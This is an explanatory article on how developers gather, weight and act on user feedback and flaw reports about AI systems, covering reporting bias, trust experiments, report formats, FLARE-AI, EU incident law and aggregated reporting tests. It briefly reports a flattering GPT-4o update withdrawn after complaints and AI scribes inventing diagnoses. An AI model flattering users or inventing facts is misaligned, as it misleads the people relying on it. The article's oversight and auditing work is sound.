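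Making feedback easy does not answer their objection, because discussing whether to use a system at all requires a different channel from reporting one output. Google PAIR's guidance addresses a smaller part of the problem by recommending that people be able to change or erase earlier feedback. It also tells designers to gather opinions from app reviews, email and call centres. These sources can include people who would never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but the company still decides what to do with their comments.

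### Who reports, and how to correct for it

Selection bias arises when the people and cases that produce feedback differ from those that do not. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty. Users flag 5% of the faulty answers and 0.5% of the sound ones, or on average 5 faulty answers and 4.5 sound ones. About 53% of the flags (5 ÷ 9.5) therefore mark a real fault, and the other 95 faults go unreported. A manager who looked only at the flags would see complaints about fewer than 1% of answers, although 10% are faulty.

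If the developer knows how likely users are to flag a fault, it can correct the count. Staff first check the flags and keep those that mark real faults. Each of these then counts for 1/r faults, where r is the probability that users flag a fault of that kind:

estimated faults = Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

Here r is 0.05, so each confirmed flag stands for 20 faults, and the 5 confirmed flags give an estimate of 100. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. If nobody has time to check the flags, the developer can use their total instead. Let N be the number of answers, F the number of flags, x the unknown number of faults, and r₁ and r₀ the rates at which users flag faulty and sound answers. Then:

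F = r₁x + r₀(N − x), which gives x = (F − r₀N) / (r₁ − r₀)

With the invented figures, x = (9.5 − 5) ÷ 0.045 = 100.

The weights matter even more when users notice some faults more easily than others. Suppose that 50 of the faults are programs that fail to run, which users flag 9% of the time, and 50 are plausible but false medical claims, which they flag 1% of the time. The average is still 5%, but users flag 4.5 broken programs and 0.5 false medical claims on average, so a team that went by the flags would conclude that broken programs were nine times as common. Giving every flag the same weight of 20 would produce the right total, 100, but split it into 90 broken programs and 10 false claims. Weighting flags on broken programs by about 11 and flags on false claims by 100 gives the correct figure of 50 each.

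A developer can estimate the reporting rates by having experts check a random sample of answers, flagged or not, and calculating what share of the faults users had reported. This audit also gives a direct estimate of how common faults are. After the audit, weighting flags lets the developer track new ones without repeating the audit every week.

The correction fails if the rates change. If a newspaper story prompted users to flag 10% of faulty answers, the old weight would turn 10 confirmed flags into an estimate of 200 faults, though the chatbot was no worse than before. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few flags. With 100 faults and a 5% reporting rate, the number of confirmed flags would typically vary by about 2.2 in either direction, which moves the estimate by about 44 faults. Weighting also doesn't identify the 95 unreported answers, so a team can use it to decide to look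 for more medical errors, but not to work out which claims to correct.

Weighting reports cannot make up for a reporting rate of zero. The rate is zero for errors that no user can recognise and for people who have no means of sending a report. Google requires Gemini users to sign in before giving feedback, and an employer can remove Copilot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 people had used none of ChatGPT's three feedback controls, and their most common reason, given by 34.6%, was that they did not know about the controls. To estimate how often these groups meet faults, a developer would have to question them or check a sample of their conversations, which may conflict with the privacy they have asked for.

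Daily users in the survey were more likely than others to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey does not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, so a developer could not use these figures to weight feedback. But they suggest that written feedback overrepresents people who already know something about AI.

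### What correcting a model does to trust

Feedback can also affect the person who gives it. In studies of human teams, people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their suggestions and less when the leader ignored them. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) similarly expected people to trust software more if it improved after their corrections and less if it did not.

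They tested this with 153 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. Boxes on the images marked where an AI system had supposedly found human faces, but the researchers had drawn them by hand. About half the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The others only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their responses would go to researchers after the task.

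The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Every participant saw 18 images in total that the system got wrong. After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy, and at the end they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably."

Participants who corrected the boxes judged the system less accurate and trusted it less. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), meaning that gaps this large would appear less than 1% of the time if correcting had no effect. The differences were small, with correcting accounting for roughly 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. The researchers found no sign that the effect went away when the system improved, even though participants noticed the improvement.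 Those who saw the system improve were more confident that it was using their corrections than those who saw no change.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them more memorable, since participants spent time redrawing a missed face but moved quickly past the correct images. Participants may also have resented the extra work. Only the people who made corrections believed that the system was learning, so the experiment could not separate these explanations from the effect of that belief.

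Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) varied the two conditions independently in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In the first of their three experiments, 107 people did the same face task with a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some participants corrected boxes and others only marked images as right or wrong, and within each group some believed that the system was learning. That belief had no detectable effect. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than the others did, but this difference was only just significant at p < 0.05. Differences in estimated accuracy (p = 0.050) and trust were not significant.

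This is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes lower trust and lower perceived accuracy as results for objective tasks, but those effects come from the 2020 experiment. The new experiment also reuses data from two of the earlier study's groups, so it is not an independent replication.

The other two experiments used text. A Naive Bayes classifier labelled 45 passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook, again with 80% accuracy in every round, and showed the five words that had most influenced each label. One group reviewed the results and was not told that the system would learn from their reviews. A second group corrected the predicted subject and rated the words, and a third did the same but also chose five words of their own. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system would use their feedback, which again was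 untrue. The first of these experiments had 144 Mechanical Turk workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The next had 94 computer science students and varied the order of the rounds. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups in trust or estimated accuracy.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective each task is. The location of a face is a matter of fact, so redrawing a box means correcting an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage, so choosing the words may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. This explanation would fit earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it.

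But the tasks differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. The text classifier gave reasons for its decisions, while the face detector showed only boxes. The second text group also doesn't fit their explanation well. Its members corrected the subject of each misclassified passage, which has an objectively right answer, yet they trusted the system about as much as people who gave no feedback. Those corrections took little work because there were only two subjects to choose from. The results may therefore depend at least as much on how long people spend on each mistake as on whether the mistake is a matter of opinion. An experiment that asked people to make quick and slow corrections to the same objective errors would help show which matters more.

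Perceptions also shifted over time in every group, though the system's accuracy never changed. Participants in the 2026 face experiment came to think the system was getting worse, while those in both text experiments thought it was getting better. The perceived improvement was much smaller among the students than among the workers, so the fixed order of the passages may have caused part of it. The researchers think that people who kept reading the classifier's word lists gradually accepted its reasoning. If so, showing reasons could lead people to trust the classifier too much.

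These results do not show that a thumbs-down button lowers trust. In both face experiments the comparison group also judged every image, so the researchers measured the effect of correcting errors compared with only marking them. Participants had to give feedback, whereas most chatbot users rate an answer only when they want to, often because they already distrust it. The software also never learned from the corrections, so the experiments could not measure trust in a product that actually changes in response to complaints, or in a company that tells users what it has changed.

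## What a usable report contains and where it is sent

A complaint helps an engineer only if it identifies the output and explains the objection. Five items are usually enough to start with: an identifier for the output, the version of the model, the input and its context, the person's judgement, and the time. A report sent to another organisation needs more detail, because the engineers there cannot look up what is missing.

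### The smallest useful record

Suppose a shop uses a model to draft emails to customers from its product sheets. One draft promises a five-year guarantee on a suitcase that is guaranteed for only two years, and the employee who notices presses the thumbs-down button. If the software records only the rating, an engineer can count it but can't tell which email it was about or what was wrong with that email.

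The engineer can use the output's identifier to open the email. The context includes the product sheet that the model received. If the sheet listed a five-year guarantee, someone has to correct it. If it listed two years, the model made the mistake, and if there was no sheet, the fault is probably in the software that searches for them. The version and the input let the engineer rerun the request and check whether the current model makes the same mistake. The time helps connect complaints with recent changes, such as the three behind the Claude Code complaints. A judgement such as "the guarantee is two years, not five" identifies the wrong sentence and gives the right answer.

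Software can supply most of these items without any work from the user. Salesforce's *Send Generation Feedback Using Models API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's AI service, requires each piece of feedback to have two identifiers, one for the feedback and one for the output it concerns. The rating, the comment and any other details are optional, and the service does not check that they make sense. Such a short record is enough as long as the company keeps a log where engineers can use the output's identifier to look up the input, the version and the time.

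### FeedbackLogs

The FeedbackLogs that Barker and colleagues propose also cover how a team asked for feedback and what it did afterwards. A log opens with a starting point, which describes the data, models and performance measures before the team consults anyone. Records of the consultations follow. The final summary describes the data, models and performance again after all the updates, so that a reader can compare it with the starting point.

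Each record begins with an elicitation field, which states whom the team consulted, why, and what it showed them. These details matter because a leading question or missing information can distort the answer. The feedback field holds the answer. Under incorporation, the team lists every update it considered, which part of the system and stage of development it belongs to, why the team chose or rejected it, and how it affected performance. A short summary completes the record. Barker and colleagues advise teams to try updates separately where possible, so that they can tell the effects apart, and to give their reasons when they decide to change nothing.

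A log for the shop's email assistant might contain this invented record:

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The model drafts emails from product sheets. Of 200 test emails that mention a guarantee, 178 (89%) give the right length. |
| Elicitation: who and why? | Six support employees, because many of their thumbs-downs concerned guarantees |
| Elicitation: how? | Each employee read 20 flagged emails beside the current product sheets and wrote down what was wrong. |
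| Feedback | Most of the wrong emails relied on sheets that the shop had since replaced. |
| Incorporation: update 1 | Delete the old sheets from the collection that the model searches. Stage: after release. Chosen because it removes the cause. Effect: 194 of 200 emails correct (97%). |
| Incorporation: update 2 | Fine-tune the model on corrected emails. Stage: training. Rejected because the old sheets would still reach the model. Effect: not measured. |
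| Summary | The shop deleted the old sheets, and accuracy on guarantees rose from 89% to 97%. |

Barker and colleagues completed a log for an imaginary project, using real measurements. The project's classifier had to recognise more than half of a set of deliberately difficult vehicle photographs, and at first it recognised 34%. Tested separately, a larger network raised this to 39%, a different loss function to 47%, and altered training images to 48%. The larger network and the altered images together reached 55%. Someone reading a log of only the final version would not have learned that neither change was enough by itself.

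Three practitioners also filled in logs for their own projects. For a team building a WhatsApp assistant for asthma patients, a clinician acted out a consultation and listed typical questions. The team considered fine-tuning on this material, but that made training unstable, so they made answering the questions a requirement for the assistant instead. At a streaming service, engineers objected that a recommendation counted as a success even if the viewer stopped watching halfway through. The service added "like" buttons, and viewers then watched more of what it recommended.

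The third log was about an online questionnaire used to decide who can receive treatment for chlamydia. The team learned from patients, clinicians and psychologists that vulnerable people might misread a question or not know the answer. It added an "I don't know" option, which leads to a help screen and sometimes to a call with a sexual health expert.

The format suited three quite different projects, but the practitioners wrote little about effects. None gave a figure, perhaps because they had to protect company information. The questionnaire team had not yet measured the result of its change. The streaming log lists engineers and data scientists as the people consulted, although Barker and colleagues present it as an example of capturing viewers' needs.

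In separate interviews, three practitioners expected one person to be responsible for each log. Two thought that person might find it a nuisance to chase colleagues for entries, but they agreed that future audits would require detailed records for many systems. Two also worried about organising large numbers of logs. One described engineers who had lost track of why their company was comparing particular versions of a product, because the product team kept its notes in different software. A shared log might have prevented this. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them a blank template, so the answers are weak evidence of whether a busy team would keep a log up to date for years.

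### Reports attached to datasets

Someone who finds a fault in a public dataset may have no contact with its publisher, and other users need to know about the fault too. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, addressed this with a shared vocabulary for describing feedback. In the working draft of W3C's *Dataset Usage Vocabulary* (2016), a piece of feedback has a creator, a body that holds the comment, and a target, which is either a whole dataset or one of the files in which the publisher distributes it. In the draft's example, a resident comments that a city's bus timetable "is missing route 3". Because the record links the comment to the dataset, any website that lists the timetable could display the comment.

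The example also contains a mistake. The resident's second comment asks whether the timetable is available in another file format, but its record points to the text of the first comment. A program that read the two records would attach the complaint about route 3 to both the dataset and the file, and lose the question. Software can check a report's format, but a correctly formatted report can still be wrong.

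The Open Geospatial Consortium, which sets standards for maps and other data about places, requires more detailed records in its newer *Geospatial User Feedback Standard* (2026). Each item of feedback must have an identifier, a short description, a date, a target and information about the person who gave it, including their field of work and level of expertise. It must also contain some actual feedback, such as a comment, a rating or an account of how the person used the data. Publishers can then break down ratings by expertise, and might give more attention to a hydrologist's low rating of a flood map than to a casual visitor's. The standard also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down codes, but they are meant for judging other people's feedback.

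For a fault in the data, OGC defines a record called a discovered issue. Only a description of the problem is compulsory. If a user of the snow office's records found that one weather station had reported temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the record could also include:

- when the user noticed the problem
- a workaround, such as converting the station's figures
- when the publisher expects to correct the data
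- a link to the corrected version
- another dataset that people could use instead

People who still use the original German Credit dataset would see from the link on its page that a corrected version exists. Publishers can also reply to an item and mark a discussion as resolved, so later readers know whether anyone has dealt with the problem. But someone who downloads a copy from another site may not see any of this.

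### Jade

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, planned to attach people's judgements to individual predictions. Its ORES service used machine learning to score edits, for example by how likely each was to damage an article. Volunteers called patrollers used the scores to decide which edits to check. The original proposal, Wikimedia Phabricator's *JADE*, described a tool that would let editors see how ORES had classified their work and dispute the result in their own words. Other editors could review the objections and hide abusive text. ORES would return the objections with its scores, so patrollers could see when someone had disputed a score.

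According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Write analysis of Jade extension's implementation*, Jade stored judgements as wiki pages in a structured text format and checked each page against a fixed template. Its developers thought of it as a kind of structured talk page that each wiki's community would govern. They also hoped to use the judgements as new training data for ORES.

Wikimedia planned to try Jade on two to four small wikis. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy pilot of Jade to a small set of wikis*, engineers worried that people might use scripts to create a Jade page for every edit, which would strain the databases. One also feared that vandals would use the pages to get text past Wikipedia's filters. The pilot never took place, and in April 2021 a developer marked the task as declined, noting that Jade was not running on any live wiki. Wikimedia stopped work on the software and archived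 it that July, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Archive Jade extension*. Nobody has therefore tested whether patrollers would have used Jade, or whether their judgements would have improved ORES.

Checking old objections also requires the old scores. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) describes a later tool for auditing ORES on English Wikipedia, but historical predictions were available only up to the end of 2019.

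### Reports that cross organisations

A fault in one company's chatbot may also exist in its competitors' products, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems and presents a form that can send one report to many organisations. The paper's broadest term is "flaw", which means a condition or behaviour that allows a system to break a stated or implied policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a condition that may lead to an incident, and security specialists call a hazard a vulnerability when it threatens a system's security.

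The table shows eight of the systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, using versions of the forms from between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Where the report goes | What it is for | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's content form | Content that breaks OpenAI's policies | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products | 4 | 7 | No |
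| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities in Anthropic's products | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Security vulnerabilities in Google's AI products | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University | Security vulnerabilities in any company's software | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
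| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on any company's AI systems | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | AI incidents that have appeared in the news | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and all three are in the table. Longpre and colleagues identify five problems with the existing arrangements. Many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The systems also accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme covers only three.

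Developers also want to know the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. But most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Whoever first receives a report also tends not to pass it on. Eight of the systems have arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors.

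The last problem is that a person may commit a crime by attaching illegal material to a report, such as a sexual image of a child produced by an image generator. Of the 12 forms, only the AI Incident Database's gave guidance about this.

FLARE-AI has eight steps. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions follow. For example, if a chatbot gave a dangerous drug dose by mistake but nobody had yet been hurt, the flaw would be a hazard, and the reporter would not have to answer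 questions about attackers.

In the second step, the reporter identifies the system and can leave contact details. Later questions cover the flaw, its effects, the policies it might break and any evidence. In the eighth step, the reporter can download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once. The form suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the developer of the affected model, CERT for a security vulnerability or an incident database for harm that has already occurred. It sends the report by email or directly to the recipient's software, in a machine-readable format. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, because a central store of reports on unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

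Routing a report depends on the reporter naming the right system, which can be difficult. The sample report in the paper lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected model, but according to its description, the reporter extracted weights from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Anyone searching the system field for those two models would miss the report. Some researchers who saw the prototype were also unsure how to report a flaw that affects several models.

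Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including AI developers, academics, security researchers and staff of incident databases. The security researchers tested prototypes of the reporting form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Feedback from the consultation led to an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model, and to separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. The ratings are separate because flattery, for instance, may seem minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions.

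The groups consulted did not include ordinary users, so it is unclear how well someone without technical knowledge could fill in the form. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports submitted through it. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs than existing channels.

### Short forms and detailed reports

The people who report flaws wanted a short form, because they feared that a long one would put others off. The recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw, judge how urgent it was and send it to the right team. Suppose, for example, that 100 people each notice a different flaw. If 60 of them complete a short form and 40% of their reports are detailed enough to use, the developer gets 24 usable reports. If only 20 complete a long form but 90% of their reports are usable, it gets 18. The short form brings in a third more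 usable reports, but staff must read three times as many reports in total.

FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It hides questions that do not apply and reuses earlier answers, for example to display the policies of the company whose product the reporter selected. But the steps for reproducing a flaw, the conversation identifier and the reporter's contact details are all optional. If a reporter fills in only the required fields, the developer may be unable to reproduce the flaw or ask the reporter about it. Requiring contact details would help the developer but could deter an employee who fears retaliation.

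Reporters cannot answer some of the questions on report forms. Academics in the consultation doubted that outsiders could tell whether a flaw came from the training data or from hidden instructions, especially in a closed system. Reporters can easily say whether they have made the flaw public or are about to. This is very useful to recipients because publication may alert attackers, but only the CERT and Google forms included the question.

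Collecting details automatically would reduce the conflict further. A button inside a chatbot can attach the output's identifier and the model's version, while an outside form relies on the user, who may not know which model a product contains. Several developers asked for a way to generate a link to the conversation automatically, which would supply much of the context without extra typing, but reporters would need to know how much of the conversation they were sharing.

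### Reports that the law requires

Users can choose whether to report a flaw, but Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A false answer that harms nobody would not normally qualify.

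The provider must notify the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may learn of an incident from a user's complaint, so a company that leaves complaints unread risks missing the deadline. The Act lets a provider send an incomplete report first, to avoid delay, and a full one later. FLARE-AI does not prepare submissions for regulators, so a provider that receives one of its reports still has to file its own.

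Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the 2024 text alone is not enough to determine when a particular provider's duty begins.

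## Turning many reports into a finding about the system

Even a complete report sent to the right team describes only one case. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application from a woman with a steady income and few debts. She may suspect discrimination, but the software might also have rejected a man with the same finances, and even a fair system makes mistakes. To find out, she would need to know how it treated other applicants. A single reproducible case can prove some faults, such as a website miscalculating a rating, but it takes many cases to show how often a system fails or whom it fails most.

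### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to gather this evidence. People who use a particular system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate how the system behaves. The administrator then acts on certain results, for example by restoring an earlier version of the model.

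The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows when it changed the model and can repair it, but can also ignore the findings or keep them private. A hospital that buys the software cannot rewrite it, but can change its own rules for using it and press the supplier for repairs. An outsider can apply legal or public pressure, but sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. For example, in 2020 and 2021 Mozilla collected data on YouTube recommendations that people regretted seeing, and found that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

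One inspiration for the proposal is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. One person's illness after a vaccination proves little, because people also fall ill for other reasons. The agencies therefore look for conditions that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because health agencies know roughly how many people of each age have had a vaccine, whereas often only the developer knows who uses a chatbot.

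Incident databases do not meet the definition because they mostly collect news events involving any AI system. One entry describes New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which was a decision by the police rather than a mistake by the software. Counting such entries would not show how any one system behaves. Companies that run bug bounties, which pay people to find faults, usually fix each fault separately without looking for patterns. Flaw-report forms such as FLARE-AI's could supply the individual reports, but somebody would still have to combine them and act on the results. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that does all three.

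Social media sometimes helps turn individual reports into evidence of a wider problem. When users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, likes and reposts on Twitter quickly showed that many people had the same problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Reddit posts describing delusions that developed over weeks of ChatGPT use did not bring such a quick response. That problem was harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that people also read the posts as individual stories instead of evidence of a pattern. Flattery was easy to demonstrate in a funny or shocking post. A fault that affects few people may never attract attention on social media.

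### What a count of reports supports

Suppose that 50 people report a harmful experience with a system, and 20 of them belong to a group that makes up a fifth of its users. If the group had no special tendency to appear among the reports, the expected number and the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically varies by chance, would be:

expected number = np = 50 × 0.2 = 10

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8

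Here n is the number of reports and p is the group's share of users. The count of 20 is about 3.5 standard deviations above 10, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high about one time in a thousand. This is strong evidence the group sends more than its share of reports. The calculation assumes the reports are independent, so it would be wrong if one person had sent ten of them or a campaign had asked members of the group to complain.

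The count is weaker evidence of how large the excess is. The group sent 20 of the 50 reports, or 40%, which is twice its share of users. But if its long-run share of reports were only 30%, it would still send 20 or more out of 50 about 8% of the time.

It is a further step from an excess of reports to an excess of harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, connect the two with a relation that amounts to:

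share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative readiness is the number of reports per harmful event in the group, divided by the average for all users. In the example the left side is 2, and either factor alone could produce that value. The table shows both possibilities for a system with 10,000 users, of whom 500 are harmed.

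| Explanation | Harmed in the group | Reports from the group | Harmed among others | Reports from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group suffers more harm | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 20 (10% of those harmed) | 300 of 8,000 (3.75%) | 30 (10% of those harmed) |
| The group reports more readily | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 20 (20% of those harmed) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 30 (7.5% of those harmed) |

The reports are identical in both rows, so no analysis of the reports alone can distinguish them. An investigator also needs a limit on how much readiness to report varies. If the group is at most b times as ready to report harm as the average user, and its share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then it suffers harm at least β/b times as often as the average. For example, if b is 1.25 and β is 1.75, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often. The limit has to come from a source other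 than the reports, such as the audits of random samples that developers can use to correct for selection bias.

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of reporting habits with US mortgage applications from 2019, which let them check who had actually been harmed. They counted a rejection as harm when the applicant's debts were low relative to their income, and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. One test looked for groups that sent more than 1.6 times their expected share of reports. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the test flagged a group after 886 reports on average, and that group's relative risk averaged 1.68. When applicants in the worst financial position were the most likely to complain, it flagged a group after only 271 reports, but the relative risk was just 1.05, so the group was hardly worse off than average. Many of the complaints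 in that case came from people whose rejection did not count as harm.

### Checking after every report

The figure of one in a thousand also holds only if the investigator decided in advance to count once, after 50 reports. Someone who checks after every report is more likely to see a striking result by chance. If the investigator raises an alarm whenever the count is, say, two standard deviations above the expected number, a false alarm is certain eventually if reports keep arriving. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the investigator checks.

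One such test compares the group's count with a threshold that rises as reports arrive. After t reports, the threshold is:

tβp + C√(2.07 t ln(m(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here m is the number of groups under observation, α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, and β is the excess that the investigator wants to rule out. Setting β to 1 tests for any excess at all. C reflects how much individual reports vary, and is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4, in the example. With one group and an α of 5%, the threshold after 50 reports is about 20.8, so a count of 20 falls just short. This value of C guarantees the false-alarm limit only for large numbers of reports. Setting C to 0.5 guarantees it for any number, but raises the threshold to about 23.5.

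Another test works like a bet. The investigator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.32 for each report from the group and by 0.92 for each other report. If a fifth of reports come from the group in the long run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. After 20 reports from the group and 30 from others, the stake is 1.32²⁰ × 0.92³⁰, or about 21.1, just above the threshold of 20.

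The multipliers depend on how much the investigator bets. Dai and colleagues adjust the bet after each report, using only the reports so far, because choosing the multipliers after seeing the results would invalidate the guarantee. Observing more groups also raises the stake needed for a finding. With five groups, the stake would have to reach 100, and the same 20 reports would leave it well short.

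Dai and colleagues applied the betting test to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and looked for any group with more than twice its share of reports. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But the researchers already knew which condition to look for. A test running at the time would have had to follow many possible side effects, or wait for doctors to suggest one, as they did with myocarditis in early 2021.

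### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

Reports often arrive as free text, so someone has to decide which ones describe the same problem before counting them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments on software that drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors at a large US hospital system used the software in 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments.

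The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings had similar numbers, and then grouped similar comments. They removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, such as praise and sentence fragments, and grouped the other 390 again. The largest cluster, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for reducing a dose gradually. Other clusters concerned missing discussions of surgery, or statements the software had attributed to the wrong person. About a quarter of the 390 comments were about wording and formatting, so not all described a danger to patients.

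Only 55 doctors had commented, and one had written 151 of the comments. The second-largest cluster, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and seemed to come mainly from one specialist. When the researchers kept no more than ten comments from each doctor, the sleep cluster shrank to 13, so at least three of those came from other doctors. Medication still accounted for about a fifth of the comments, which suggests that this finding did not depend on a few prolific doctors.

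Doctors can also correct a mistake in a note without reporting it. In a separate survey, in which most respondents used other companies' scribes, some doctors praised the notes as accurate while others described invented diagnoses and examination findings. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as a sign that safety problems exist, not of how common they are. The hospital could use the clusters to decide what to check. For example, it could compare a random sample of medication instructions with what the doctors said.

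### How users investigate together

Users sometimes investigate a suspected fault without waiting for an administrator. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how this usually happens. Someone notices a problem during ordinary use and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. In some cases, the company then changes the system.

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only the lighter-skinned user, and did so again when the user swapped their positions. Others posted a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, so users swapped the two men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell.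 Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it. After the complaints, it said it would rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

By changing one feature at a time, these users ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for the result with that pair of photographs. Their posts were good evidence that something was wrong. But because people chose which pictures to try, and striking results were probably the most likely to spread, the posts were not a reliable measure of how often the software favoured lighter skin.

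Reports with strong evidence do not always get more publicity than reports without it. Some small business owners believed that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum and attracted wide attention, but their lawsuits failed for lack of scientific evidence. Users of the hotel site Booking.com gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and found that the overall score was still 2.5 out of 10. This demonstrated the fault but received little publicity, perhaps because the users could only mention it in hotel reviews and had less to lose than the business owners. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1, which Shen and colleagues think was probably an indirect result of the complaints.

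### WeAudit

Companies can also organise such investigations. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where people can test an image generator, compare the results of two prompts side by side, report what seems harmful and discuss one another's reports. In a three-week study, 45 students at a US university used it to test the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes in class, and could then continue the discussion online. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

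The researchers showed the results to 10 people who evaluate generative AI in industry. These practitioners found the explanations of who might be harmed, and why, useful for deciding what to change. They also valued a checkbox that let students say a problem was relevant to their own identity, because it gave a report more weight without asking for detailed personal data. Several said they would give priority to reports that had surprised other users, partly because the outputs might attract attention on social media. Deng and colleagues criticise this reason for putting the company's reputation before the people affected.

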